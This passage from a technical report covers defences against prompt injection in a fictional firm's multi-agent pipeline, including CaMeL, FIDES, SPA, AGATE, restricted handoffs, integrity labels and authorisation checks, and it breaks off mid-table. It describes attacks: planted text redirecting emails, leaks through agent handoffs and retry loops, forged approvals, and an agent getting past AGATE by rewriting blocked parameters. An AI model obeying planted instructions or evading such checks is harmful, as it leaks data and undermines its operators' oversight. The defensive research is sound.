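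The planted text could make the reader return the attacker's address, and the code would then send Larkhill's quote there. A reader that sees private data could also leak it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case in which the reader copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends that reply as designed.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and assistants less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake exposes the planner to outside text. He also warned against feeding one model's output into another, as Tarnfield's chain does.

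### What CaMeL adds

Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a more developed form of the pattern, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits its designers with finding the address flaw in his version. CaMeL's planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the plan, records which values came from which others, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

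In the Larkhill example, the interpreter would record that the address came from an outside email. Tarnfield's policy could let a quote go to an address that a salesperson has confirmed and require a person's approval for any other. A policy that accepted every address in the CRM would be useless, because lead intake copies addresses into the CRM from a public form.

With such tags in place, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves for one example plan that the private notes never leak, whatever the reading agent does. But if the attacker can see refused requests, a refusal that shows the contents of the blocked message can reveal the notes, while one that names only the blocked tool reveals nothing. Tarnfield should therefore keep detailed error messages away from prospects.

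The software that enforces this separation can also leak secrets. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nothing tracks. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, plus versions of those tasks with planted text. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that its approach "effectively solves" the benchmark, along with its caveats that prompt injection remains unsolved and that users have to write and maintain the policies.

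Later tests by other researchers also found that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but with a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL with its security policies switched on cut attack success from 28.3% to 0.4% and the completion of ordinary tasks from 87.0% to 40.4%. Both papers present rival defences, which gave the researchers little reason to tune CaMeL for its best score. Garby and colleagues, who also offer an alternative, report that switching on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks.

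One cause of the loss is that the planner fixes its plan before seeing any data. If Larkhill's email asks for a meeting instead of a quote, the program has no step for arranging the meeting. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the pattern can't solve tasks in which the untrusted text specifies the actions, such as changing seven settings listed in a support email.

The planner may also fail to detect a wrong answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a nearby period when they couldn't find data for the requested one, and the program kept running. At Tarnfield, scoring could likewise use a hotel's 2024 staff numbers after requesting this year's.

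Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite losses of up to 30% for systems of this kind but argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because it compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve its consequential actions. They therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, the label-based system FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own system, which gives the planner the policies in advance, completed 59.1%.

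The effect of isolation depends on how closely Tarnfield supervises the outreach agent now. Isolation will probably reduce the work the agent completes if it already sends emails unsupervised, but it could let the agent do more of its work alone if a salesperson currently has to approve every email.

### When every agent is protected but the handoff is not

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. They built a system in which an orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent, and all three ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained planted text.

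The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans because their planners never saw the database's contents. But the orchestrator's program included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and named values, which it can't. The interpreter won't run a request if anything in the instruction came from a tool's output.

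They tested the repair on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
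| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used the handoff. Such attacks were rare, but the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit handoffs, and a real attacker's could be.

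Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss of usefulness from multi-CaMeL modest, which is fair for Fable 5 but not for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points in total and gained no measured security, since no attack had worked on it to begin with. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large tests. They ran their own tests without security policies, so a changed email address would still have got through. Adding policies would probably have reduced usefulness further.

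Multi-CaMeL assumes that each agent has one parent that calls it and receives its answer. Tarnfield's agents also communicate through shared CRM records, which the design doesn't yet cover. Tarnfield can still apply the idea by giving each ticket one field for the approved task and another for customers' words, and restricting the coding agent's planner to the task field.

### A restricted handoff at Tarnfield

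Named values keep text away from a planner, but sometimes an agent has to know something about the text to decide what to do. A restricted handoff gives it a few facts in fixed formats. Suppose Tarnfield lets lead intake pass on only these four fields, and ordinary code rejects everything else:

| Field | What the code accepts | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Any text | Write an instruction |
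| Employee count | A whole number from 1 to 500,000 | Give a false number |
| Country | An entry from a list of countries | Choose the wrong country |
| Request type | Price, demonstration, integration, contract, partnership or other | Choose the wrong type |

An instruction, link or forged approval in the form's comments box now stops at lead intake. Lead intake may still obey the instruction, but it can only produce those four values. The attacker can choose any value the code accepts, so each one has to be safe for a stranger to choose. If the code accepted a seventh request type for customers with an approved discount, anyone could claim the discount.

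The company name removes much of this protection, because a 200-character field has room for a complete instruction and every agent that reads the name is exposed to it. A 40-character limit would help but wouldn't rule out a short attack. *Twin Agent* (2026) observes that successful attacks on the strongest models seem to need fairly long text. Banning suspicious words would also reject real hotels, since their names can contain almost any word.

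It's better to keep the company's name away from the models. Ordinary code can look the company up in Tarnfield's purchased data, pass on only its record number, and insert the name into the email after the outreach agent has written it. A newly opened hotel won't be in the data, so a salesperson will have to handle that lead.

The enrichment agent still reads company websites, and an attacker can enter a site they control in the form. Tarnfield therefore needs another restricted handoff between enrichment and scoring. Without it, the text removed at intake can still reach the scoring agent through the attacker's website.

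Format checks can't show whether an employee count is true. Suppose the scoring code values a deal at $20 per employee, and a rival invents a hotel chain with 4,000 staff. The code accepts the count because it is a whole number in the permitted range, and it values the lead at $80,000. Lowering the maximum to reject this count would also exclude real chains of that size. Verifying the count requires a source that the rival doesn't control.

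*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* tested handoffs limited to numbers, yes-or-no values and fixed choices. It also capped list length, because a long list could encode a message. A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review and used the median of each, which limits how much one dishonest reviewer can shift the result. A calendar agent received meeting times from a fixed list. Attack success fell from 31.7% to 0% for shopping and from 63.0% to 0% for the calendar, with no loss of usefulness.

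Bug fixing was a harder case. One model read the bug report and passed on the type of bug and the numbers identifying suspicious files and lines. A second model, which couldn't see the report, wrote three repair plans, and a judge that could see it returned only the number of the best plan. Attack success fell from 98.9% to 0%, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. The researchers attribute the drop in fixes to the loss of details that reporters had given in their own words.

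The loss at Tarnfield could be larger because the test set excluded requests for new features, which are most of what Tarnfield's chain sends to its coding agent. Although a file and line number can locate a bug, they can't describe a feature that doesn't exist yet, such as a payroll export.

### Message filters and Salesforce's A2X Guard

A filter lets free text through unless it detects a problem, so agents lose less information. The simplest filters look for particular phrases or values. Saboo and Dong's demonstration for a $149 order includes one that blocks any refund command that doesn't contain "149.00". A command that refunded $10,000 and mentioned 149.00 elsewhere could pass.

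Salesforce's A2X Guard instead uses a trained model to check messages from outside agents, such as a shopper's personal assistant, before they reach a company's systems. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in December. A2X Guard uses the conversation so far and the company's written policies to score each message on 17 kinds of risk, then passes the message, holds it for a person or blocks it.

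In Salesforce's own test, A2X Guard caught 75% of 1,608 policy violations in 391 conversations and raised false alarms on about 2.3% of harmless messages. A general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, caught 79% but flagged about a third of the harmless messages. The medium version of A2X Guard took 68 milliseconds per message, compared with about 800 for GPT-6 Luna.

A low rate of false alarms matters because people stop reading alerts when most of them are false. If Tarnfield's agents exchanged 2,000 harmless messages a day, a 2.3% rate would mean 46 false alarms a day, while GPT-6 Luna's rate would mean about 660. But A2X Guard still missed a quarter of the violations. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, there would be a 94% chance that at least one got through. Salesforce tested the guard on conversations with outside agents in retail, travel, finance and insurance, so the results don't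 show how well it would work between a company's own agents.

Filters have an advantage over fixed formats when the danger builds up over a conversation. Joseph and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to have a manager's approval, cites a deadline and gradually widens its request. Each message may look harmless, and a format check that handles messages separately can't connect them. I'd use a filter where free text has to pass, but I'd never give an agent more authority because a filter is in place.

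### Which agents need the customer's own words

Sales and product teams have good reasons to resist isolation. An email that mentions a hotel's trouble with night shifts is more persuasive than one that says "request type: integration". A product manager also learns more from a complaint than from its category. But only some of Tarnfield's agents need those words:

| Agent | Does it need outside text? | What Tarnfield can do |
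|---|---|---|
| Lead intake | Yes | Let it return only the four fields |
| Enrichment | Yes | Let it return only fixed fields |
| Scoring | No | Give it numbers and categories |
| Outreach | Yes | Limit it to one prospect's emails and record |
| Reporting | Only one lead at a time | Let ordinary code count the results |
| Feedback analysis | Yes | Let it return only categories and ticket numbers |
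| Requirements | Often | Have a product manager choose the text it sees |
| Ticket filing | No | Replace it with ordinary code that copies the approved specification |
| Coding | Not directly | Give it the approved specification |

For outreach, Tarnfield can have a reading agent with no tools write the personal paragraph of each email, while ordinary code adds the price and sends the email to a confirmed address. The paragraph can still contain a false promise, or a harmful link if the code doesn't remove links. But the agent sees only one prospect's record, so it can't reveal another hotel's prices.

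Separation is hardest for the requirements agent, because a specification written without customers' words may describe the wrong product. Kolluri and colleagues let a user vouch for a piece of text once instead of approving each action based on it, so an email listing ten tasks requires one decision instead of ten. A product manager at Tarnfield could similarly vouch for selected quotations before the requirements agent sees them. She would have to read them carefully, because later agents will trust any planted sentence she misses.

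## Tracking where each piece of information came from

Before a product manager at Tarnfield vouches for a customer's quotation, she needs to know its provenance, meaning who wrote it and which agents have changed it since. The word "provenance" can refer to a log kept for later investigation, a signature that shows who sent a message, or an integrity label that limits what a piece of data may influence.

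### Logs, signatures and labels

Suppose a rival submits the fictitious hotel chain with 4,000 staff, and the scoring agent values the lead at $80,000.

| Kind of provenance | What it proves | What it doesn't prove | Use for the $80,000 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | What the logging software observed | That the software observed everything, or that the data is true | An investigator can trace the staff count back to the web form |
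| Signature | That the holder of a key signed exactly this text | That the text is true, or that nobody steered the signer | Tarnfield can confirm that the scoring agent wrote the figure |
| Integrity label | That no untrusted source affected data marked trusted, provided the source labels were correct | That trusted data is true, or that untrusted data is false | Ordinary code can stop the figure from triggering a discount |

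A valid signature on a summary is no evidence that the summary is true, because an agent misled by planted text still signs what it writes.

A log can be mostly accurate and still contain false entries or miss real events. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared their log of one agent platform with the platform's own records. All 37 runs and 37 tool calls matched, but the log also contained a run that had never happened, and it missed an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after its tool had finished.

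Logs and signatures help people judge data, while labels let software restrict its use before any harm occurs.

### How labels combine

Integrity labels are based on information-flow control, a method much older than language models. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) assigns each piece of data a security class and lets information move only where the order of the classes allows it. Early systems used such rules to keep secrets from people without clearance. In 1977, Kenneth Biba applied the idea to trustworthiness, with the rule that low-integrity data must not influence anything that requires higher integrity. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) bases its rules for AI agents on this work.

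The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). An output takes the least trusted label among its inputs. If z comes from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), with T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

Here ℓ is the label, and ⊔ (the join) combines two labels. A language model's inputs are everything in its prompt, because any part of the prompt could have affected the answer.

Labels can also name people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes integrity labels that list everyone who might have written the data, and confidentiality labels that list everyone who may read it. When an agent combines two documents, the result's integrity label lists everyone who might have written either one, but only people who may read both documents may read the result. If sales and finance may read Tarnfield's price list, and finance and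 legal may read a hotel's contract, only finance may read a note based on both.

Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential action may run only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. For a tool f with n arguments, this means ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T.
- **Permitted flow:** data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel may read the data.

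The permitted-flow rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an attacker can steal. A company can relax the trusted-action rule for particular arguments. For example, it can require a trusted recipient for an email but allow untrusted text in the body.

### FIDES, step by step

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built these rules into an agent called FIDES. They start from a basic planner, the part of an agent that decides what to do next. With labels added, it works like this:

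1. The software adds the newest message to the conversation history and combines the message's label with the history's label.
2. If the message came from the user or a tool, the software sends the whole history to the model. The model's reply takes the history's label.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, ordinary code checks the call against the policy and runs the tool only if the call passes.
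4. The tool's result takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. The process then returns to step 1.
5. If the reply is a final answer, the software gives it to the user.

Suppose a product manager asks an agent to read this week's support tickets and open an engineering ticket for the most common bug. Her request is trusted, so the agent may read the support tickets. The text of those tickets is untrusted, and once it enters the history, everything the model proposes is untrusted too. The code then refuses to open the engineering ticket, even if every customer was honest.

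FIDES avoids some of these refusals with a refined version of the dual-model pattern. The software hides a value in a variable only if the value is less trusted than the conversation. It does this field by field, so the planner might receive a ticket's number and date but not its text. When the planner passes a variable to a tool, the software inserts the contents, with their original label, just before the policy check.

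An isolated model can answer questions about the hidden text, and its answers are stored in new variables. The planner can also inspect a variable directly, but doing so adds the contents to the history and lowers the history's label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attackers succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few successes, but the researchers reviewed them and concluded that no attack had succeeded against either system. In some of these cases, the attack had changed the wording of an answer but not the agent's actions. Tarnfield couldn't dismiss those cases as easily, because its agents use each other's answers as input.

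The checks made both planners less useful, although hiding data recovered some of the loss:

| Type of task | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% completed | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policy let many travel tools use untrusted data, so the checks didn't lower the basic planner's score. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its travel score rose to 68%. Averaged over the four task types, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic planner with checks on when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1.

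The absence of successful attacks also depends on how the researchers labeled the fields. They marked a field untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it, so no attack in the test could arrive through a trusted field. Tarnfield has no list of attacks to base its labels on. If it marks purchased company data as trusted and an attacker gets false data into the supplier's database, the checks will let that data through.

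FIDES also can't prevent every leak. It tracks data that an agent copies or transforms, but someone may still learn a secret by watching what the agent does. If outreach sends a special offer only to hotels that the CRM marks as likely to cancel, a hotel that receives the offer can guess that it was marked.

### Does the language model enforce FIDES's rules?

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) claims that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model. If that were true, an attacker who confused the model could get around the policies.

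The published algorithm contradicts the claim. The model proposes a tool call, but ordinary code compares the labels with the policy and decides whether the call runs. The model can choose to inspect a hidden variable, but it can't stop the code from then lowering the conversation's label. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, explaining that it serves a different purpose and wouldn't fit into their benchmarks.

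FlowSeal, a system for stopping agents from leaking protected records, relies partly on a model's judgement. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, an isolated model decides whether the message reveals any of those records. FlowSeal's security proof holds only if that model makes no mistakes. The system performed well in its developers' tests, leaking 0–3.3% of sensitive items, depending on the attack.

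The attacks they designed are useful for testing any label policy. In one, the attacker gives an agent a shared page of true and false statements about someone and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the attacker learns that the remaining statements are true. A rival could send Tarnfield's outreach agent a shared list of hotels and ask it to remove any that aren't customers. A policy that checked only outgoing emails would miss this leak. To prevent it with FIDES, Tarnfield would have to treat the deletion as a consequential action, or as a message to everyone who can read the list.

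### One outsider among 200 feedback items

Suppose Tarnfield's feedback analysis agent summarises 200 items, 199 written by employees and one by a stranger. Under the combination rule, the whole summary is untrusted, just as if strangers had written all 200. The coding agent can't act on it without an exception to the policy.

The rule is inconvenient but justified, because the stranger's item could have changed any sentence in the summary. Even if each item independently has only a 1% chance of containing outside text, 87% of 200-item summaries will be untrusted (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

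Tarnfield could have the agent summarise the employees' items in a conversation that never includes the stranger's. Tarnfield would then have one trusted summary and one untrusted item. But employees often paste customers' emails into their notes, and a label based on which user account created the note would mark the pasted text as trusted.

If Tarnfield needs a single summary, it has several ways to make use of it:

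| Method | What it allows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the summary from the planner | The agent can store or forward it without reading it | The summary may be false, and the next agent may have to read it |
| Extract limited fields | The agent can act on a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list | The attacker may control that answer |
| Find which items mattered | The result can take the labels of fewer items | The method may overlook an item's influence |
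| Have a person raise the label | The agent can use the full text as trusted | The person may approve planted text |

**Hiding the summary** works when the agent can plan its actions without knowing what the summary says. For example, the ticket-filing agent could attach the summary to a ticket without reading it. Costa and colleagues point out that one malicious email could still make the isolated model produce an empty summary. Hiding also doesn't help when the right action depends on the text, which is the case in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

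**Extracting limited fields** works like Tarnfield's restricted handoffs. FIDES can include a value's type in its label, so a policy could reject untrusted text but accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer. Such an answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among Tarnfield's twenty product features carries about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20). Even one bit can cause harm if it determines whether a customer gets a refund.

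Costa and colleagues describe an agent that schedules meetings. The agent receives only a yes-or-no answer about whether an email requests a meeting. If it does, an isolated model extracts the details for the calendar tool. An attacker can't redirect the agent to another task, but can still choose the date and the participants. The version of FIDES in their AgentDojo tests didn't restrict answers this way, so the results don't measure how well the restriction works.

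**Finding which items mattered** could keep the label of the stranger's item off a summary that barely used it. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Siddiqui and others that looks for a smaller set of inputs producing a similar answer. It then generates the answer again from that set alone, and the new answer takes only that set's labels. If the stranger's item isn't in the set, its text can't reach the new summary directly, but it may still have affected which items the method selected. Tarnfield would also lose the stranger's request, even if it was a good one.

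Other systems use a model to estimate which inputs influenced an answer, without regenerating the answer. This is riskier because a wrong estimate can lead the system to label attacker-influenced text as trusted.

**Having a person raise the label**, called endorsement, keeps all the information. The person should see the original items, because a poisoned summary can look reasonable. Reviewing 200 items could take an hour, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent summarise them.

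### Planning for fewer interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce the burden of endorsement with Prudentia, a version of FIDES published in February 2026. The planner must explain why it needs the contents of a hidden variable and list the actions it will take afterwards before it opens the variable. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, or read it without endorsement if the remaining actions don't require trust.

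With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions in total across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use websites, no attack succeeded and Prudentia needed no human decisions. That test was easy in one respect, because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading any hidden text.

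Kolluri and colleagues counted the decisions but didn't involve real users. They assumed that a person would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones, but they acknowledge that people tire of repeated prompts and that an attacker may manipulate what a prompt shows.

Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but each endorsement then covers more actions, including any planted request that the user overlooks. The prompt should therefore show the text's source and label, using information that the agent can't edit.

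### Keeping labels between requests: SPA

An agent that keeps no memory between tasks can discard its labels when each task ends. An agent with memory has to store them, or it could later treat untrusted text as trusted. Suppose a hotel's email on Monday gives the outreach agent a new address for contracts, and the agent saves it. On Friday, a salesperson asks the agent to send a contract to the saved address. Her request is trusted, but the agent needs the stored label to tell that the address came from an untrusted email.

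SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what it represents. When a new request arrives, the planner sees only the descriptions. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, using six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, have an isolated model process text, show something to the user, choose between branches, or repeat an action.

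Ordinary code then follows the labels through the whole plan. A retrieved value keeps its old label, and a summary of untrusted text stays untrusted. If an untrusted value determines which branch to take, every action in either branch is also untrusted. The code rejects the plan if any tool call would break the policy, and the planner doesn't get a second attempt. This prevents the planner from revising an unsafe plan until one version passes, but it also means a single bad step ends the request.

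Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own version, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests:

| Test | Tasks completed without labels | Tasks completed with labels | Attack success without labels | Attack success with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The labels reduced the number of tasks SPA completed by nearly half. In the single-request test, the label check stopped about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted data. The model was GPT-5.4 nano, which is small, so a stronger planner might find more plans that pass the check.

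The security benefit looks tiny because few attacks succeeded even without labels. Writing the plan before reading any outside text already stopped nearly all of them. Even when the researchers let the planner read stored values from earlier requests, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They call their attack a weak test of text planted in memory to affect later requests, so the experiment measured the labels' drawbacks much better than their benefit.

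Memory worked well with labels. When a request needed information that an earlier one had saved, its plan retrieved that information 89.9% of the time with labels, compared with 95.4% without them.

### Matching copied text: AGATE

AGATE, published in September 2026, checks both who authorised an action and where its data came from. The company has to allow the action in its settings, or the platform has to record a real approval; a sentence claiming approval isn't enough.

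AGATE traces data to its source by storing fingerprints of overlapping 12-character pieces of the files, web pages and tool results that an agent reads. When the agent tries to send or write data across a protected boundary, ordinary code looks for the same pieces in the outgoing data. It then checks whether the policy allows data from that source to go to that destination.

Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attack chains to study how agents behave without AGATE, so the records don't show how many attacks it stops. Agents carried out the attack in 23 of 52 runs in one batch, whose instructions looked routine, and in 12 of 46 runs in another, whose text exposed the attack's purpose. The batches used different tasks, so the wording may not explain the difference.

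An evaluation of AGATE's decisions covered 12 business scenarios, including refunds and mailbox maintenance. Agents made the targeted tool call in all 12 scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only observe, and in two on a platform where it could block calls. One of those two calls was a legitimate message. The platforms also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't reliably measure AGATE's effect.

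The other call showed that AGATE can miss untrusted data once an agent rewrites it. A file in the agent's memory falsely claimed that the user had given standing approval to delete emails permanently. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt to delete emails because the data matched an untrusted source. After the agent rewrote the parameters, the text no longer matched, and AGATE let the request through. The tool was simulated, so nobody lost any email.

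AGATE also blocked legitimate work. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, it refused at least one action. Of the eight refusals, five involved ordinary reuse of a file's contents, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied a configured rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many of these tasks the agents still finished.

Tarnfield would probably have both problems. Its reporting agent paraphrases leads, so a text match could fail at the first summary. Outreach often has a good reason to repeat a prospect's own words in a reply, which would produce a match. Text matching works better for data that agents must copy exactly, such as access keys and bank account numbers.

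Integrity labels have the opposite weakness. Because they depend on what the agent read rather than what it wrote, no amount of paraphrasing removes them, but they also mark a lot of harmless text as untrusted.

### A provenance record for one CRM field

For a single CRM field, Tarnfield needs enough detail for code to apply a rule and for a person to check the result. The record for the fictitious chain's deal value could look like this:

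| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Field and value | Estimated deal value, lead 4127: $80,000 |
| Writer and time | Scoring agent, under its own account, 6 October 2026, 09:14 |
| Direct inputs | Employee count, version 1; price per employee, version 12 |
| Original sources | Web form from an unknown sender; Tarnfield's price list |
| Processing | Ordinary code multiplied 4,000 by $20 |
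| Integrity label | Untrusted, because of the employee count |
| Permitted readers | Sales and finance |
| Endorsements | None |

The original sources need their own row because the direct inputs can be misleading. The scoring agent takes the employee count from the company's own CRM, which looks like a trusted source, but the number came from a web form. Version numbers matter because another agent may later overwrite the count. After an attack, Tarnfield can also follow the same links forwards to find affected outputs.

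The processing row determines which labels to combine. When ordinary code multiplies two numbers, the result depends only on those numbers, so only their labels matter. If a language model estimates the value after reading the whole lead record, the result must take the least trusted label in that record, even if that label belongs to a comment the model may have ignored.

An endorsement should record who approved the value, when they approved it, and the exact value. If an agent later changes $80,000 to $90,000, the endorsement no longer applies. The endorsement should also record what the person checked, since someone can confirm that a hotel chain exists without confirming that it has 4,000 staff.

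Ordinary code should record the source of each piece of information, and no agent should be able to edit that record. Otherwise, planted text could cause the scoring agent to mark its own output as trusted. Shim and colleagues take ownership information from email sender fields and document permissions instead of having a model guess it. A verified sender address identifies an account, but it doesn't show whether the person using it is honest.

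Agents should also see as little of the record as possible. If the record includes an excerpt from the original web form, any agent that reads it is exposed to the planted text again. An agent usually needs only the label and a description such as "estimated deal value", and an investigator can open the source.

### When data enters another company's product

This record is useful only where software reads it. Suppose Tarnfield exports its leads to an outside email product that has fields for the company name and deal value but none for an integrity label. The $80,000 deal value arrives without its label, so the product's agents can use it as if an employee had checked it. The list of permitted readers is also lost unless Tarnfield recreates it in the product's settings.

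A custom label field preserves the information but doesn't enforce anything. The other product's code would have to check the label before each action and combine it correctly with other labels. The companies would also have to agree on what "trusted" means. Tarnfield might use it for a number that an employee verified, while the supplier might use it for any number that came from a paying customer.

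A signature could show that Tarnfield attached the label and that nobody changed it on the way. The receiving company would still have to decide whether to rely on Tarnfield's labelling. If the company's own agent then summarises the data, Tarnfield's signature does not cover the summary.

Getting data back is more dangerous than sending it out, because untrusted data can look trusted when it returns. Suppose Tarnfield sends the fictitious chain's details to a data supplier, which adds them to its database. A month later, the enrichment agent buys a profile of the chain that lists 4,000 employees. The profile seems to confirm the number in the web form, but both numbers came from the same rival.

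When an outside product answers a request directly, SPA gives the answer the least trusted label among those on the data sent to the product and the standard label the company has assigned to that product. An answer based on an untrusted employee count therefore stays untrusted, however reputable the supplier is.

The rule can't connect a profile bought in November with a form sent in October. Unless the supplier discloses where it got the number, Tarnfield should keep the purchased count in a separate field and not treat the match as confirmation.

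## Checking the final action without relying on other agents' approval

Suppose planted text gets past Tarnfield's isolation and labels, and the outreach agent prepares to email 4,000 people a 40% discount. Adding a tenth agent to review outgoing emails might not stop this, because the reviewer has to read the reasons for the request, and those come from the same lead record that contains the planted text. On the map, the reviewer would be another agent that text from the lead form can reach. Its approval is also only a message, so anyone who can steer the reviewer can produce an approval.

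An authorisation check is ordinary code that applies a rule to an action just before it runs, whatever any agent says about it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) reports a broad consensus that a model should not authorise its own actions. It compares this to the reference monitor of the 1970s, a trusted component that every request for access had to pass through.

### Facts that agents cannot write

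A check written in ordinary code can still be fooled if it relies on data that an agent can write. Suppose the check reads a CRM field called "discount approved", and the outreach agent can write to that field. Planted text can make the agent fill it in, and the check will pass. The check must therefore use facts that no agent can write. *Kairos* does this with a monitor that keeps a list of values from trusted sources, and nothing the agent produces can add to that list. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rules. Text that looks like company policy counts as policy only if its authority comes from a source that outsiders can't write to, such as a protected policy store or a user's explicit confirmation.

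*Before the Tool Call* (2026) sets out what such a check needs:

- It gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, with no model involved.
- It answers every valid request with allow, deny or escalate.
- It refuses if the agent's identity has expired or the rules are unavailable.
- The action has no other way to run.
- It keeps a signed record of each decision.

The fourth requirement is easy to miss. If outreach also has a password for Tarnfield's ordinary mail server, it can send emails without going through the check.

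An agent may also widen a task when passing it to another agent. *MasDrift* (2026) derives permissions from the user's original request, and agents can narrow those permissions when they delegate but can't widen them. If a salesperson asks for a quote for Larkhill Hotels, no later agent can extend the request to other hotels. A separate agent turns the request into rules. It sees only the request and the list of available tools, so text from a lead form can't reach it.

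### What happened when the reviewer failed

In September 2026, Safin and colleagues tested whether checks of this kind still work after an attacker has taken over the reviewer. Their chain had four agents. A supervisor, a simple program without a model, ran the other three in a fixed order. A researcher retrieved documents, a validator decided whether to approve the task, and an executor carried it out on a database of 1,000 email records from the energy company Enron. The team ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds each, for a total of 180 runs per main test.

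Before acting, the executor could require a signed token and a policy check. Only someone with the secret key could produce the token, and it worked once, for one task. The policy check was a program that used the proposed action and the data involved to determine whether the rules allowed the action. It did not use the validator's verdict or read the retrieved documents.

The study used two main measures:

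- **Unsafe action rate:** the number of unsafe tasks that ran, divided by the number of unsafe tasks.
- **Judgment bypass rate:** the number of unsafe tasks under attack in which the attacker got past the validator's review, divided by the number of unsafe tasks under attack.

A company that measured only the first could believe its reviewer was working when the policy check was doing all the work.

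In the first attack, which the researchers call memory poisoning, a routine replaced the validator and forged its approvals. In the second, a retrieved document contained a false statement that someone had already approved the task.

| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks executed | Reviews bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
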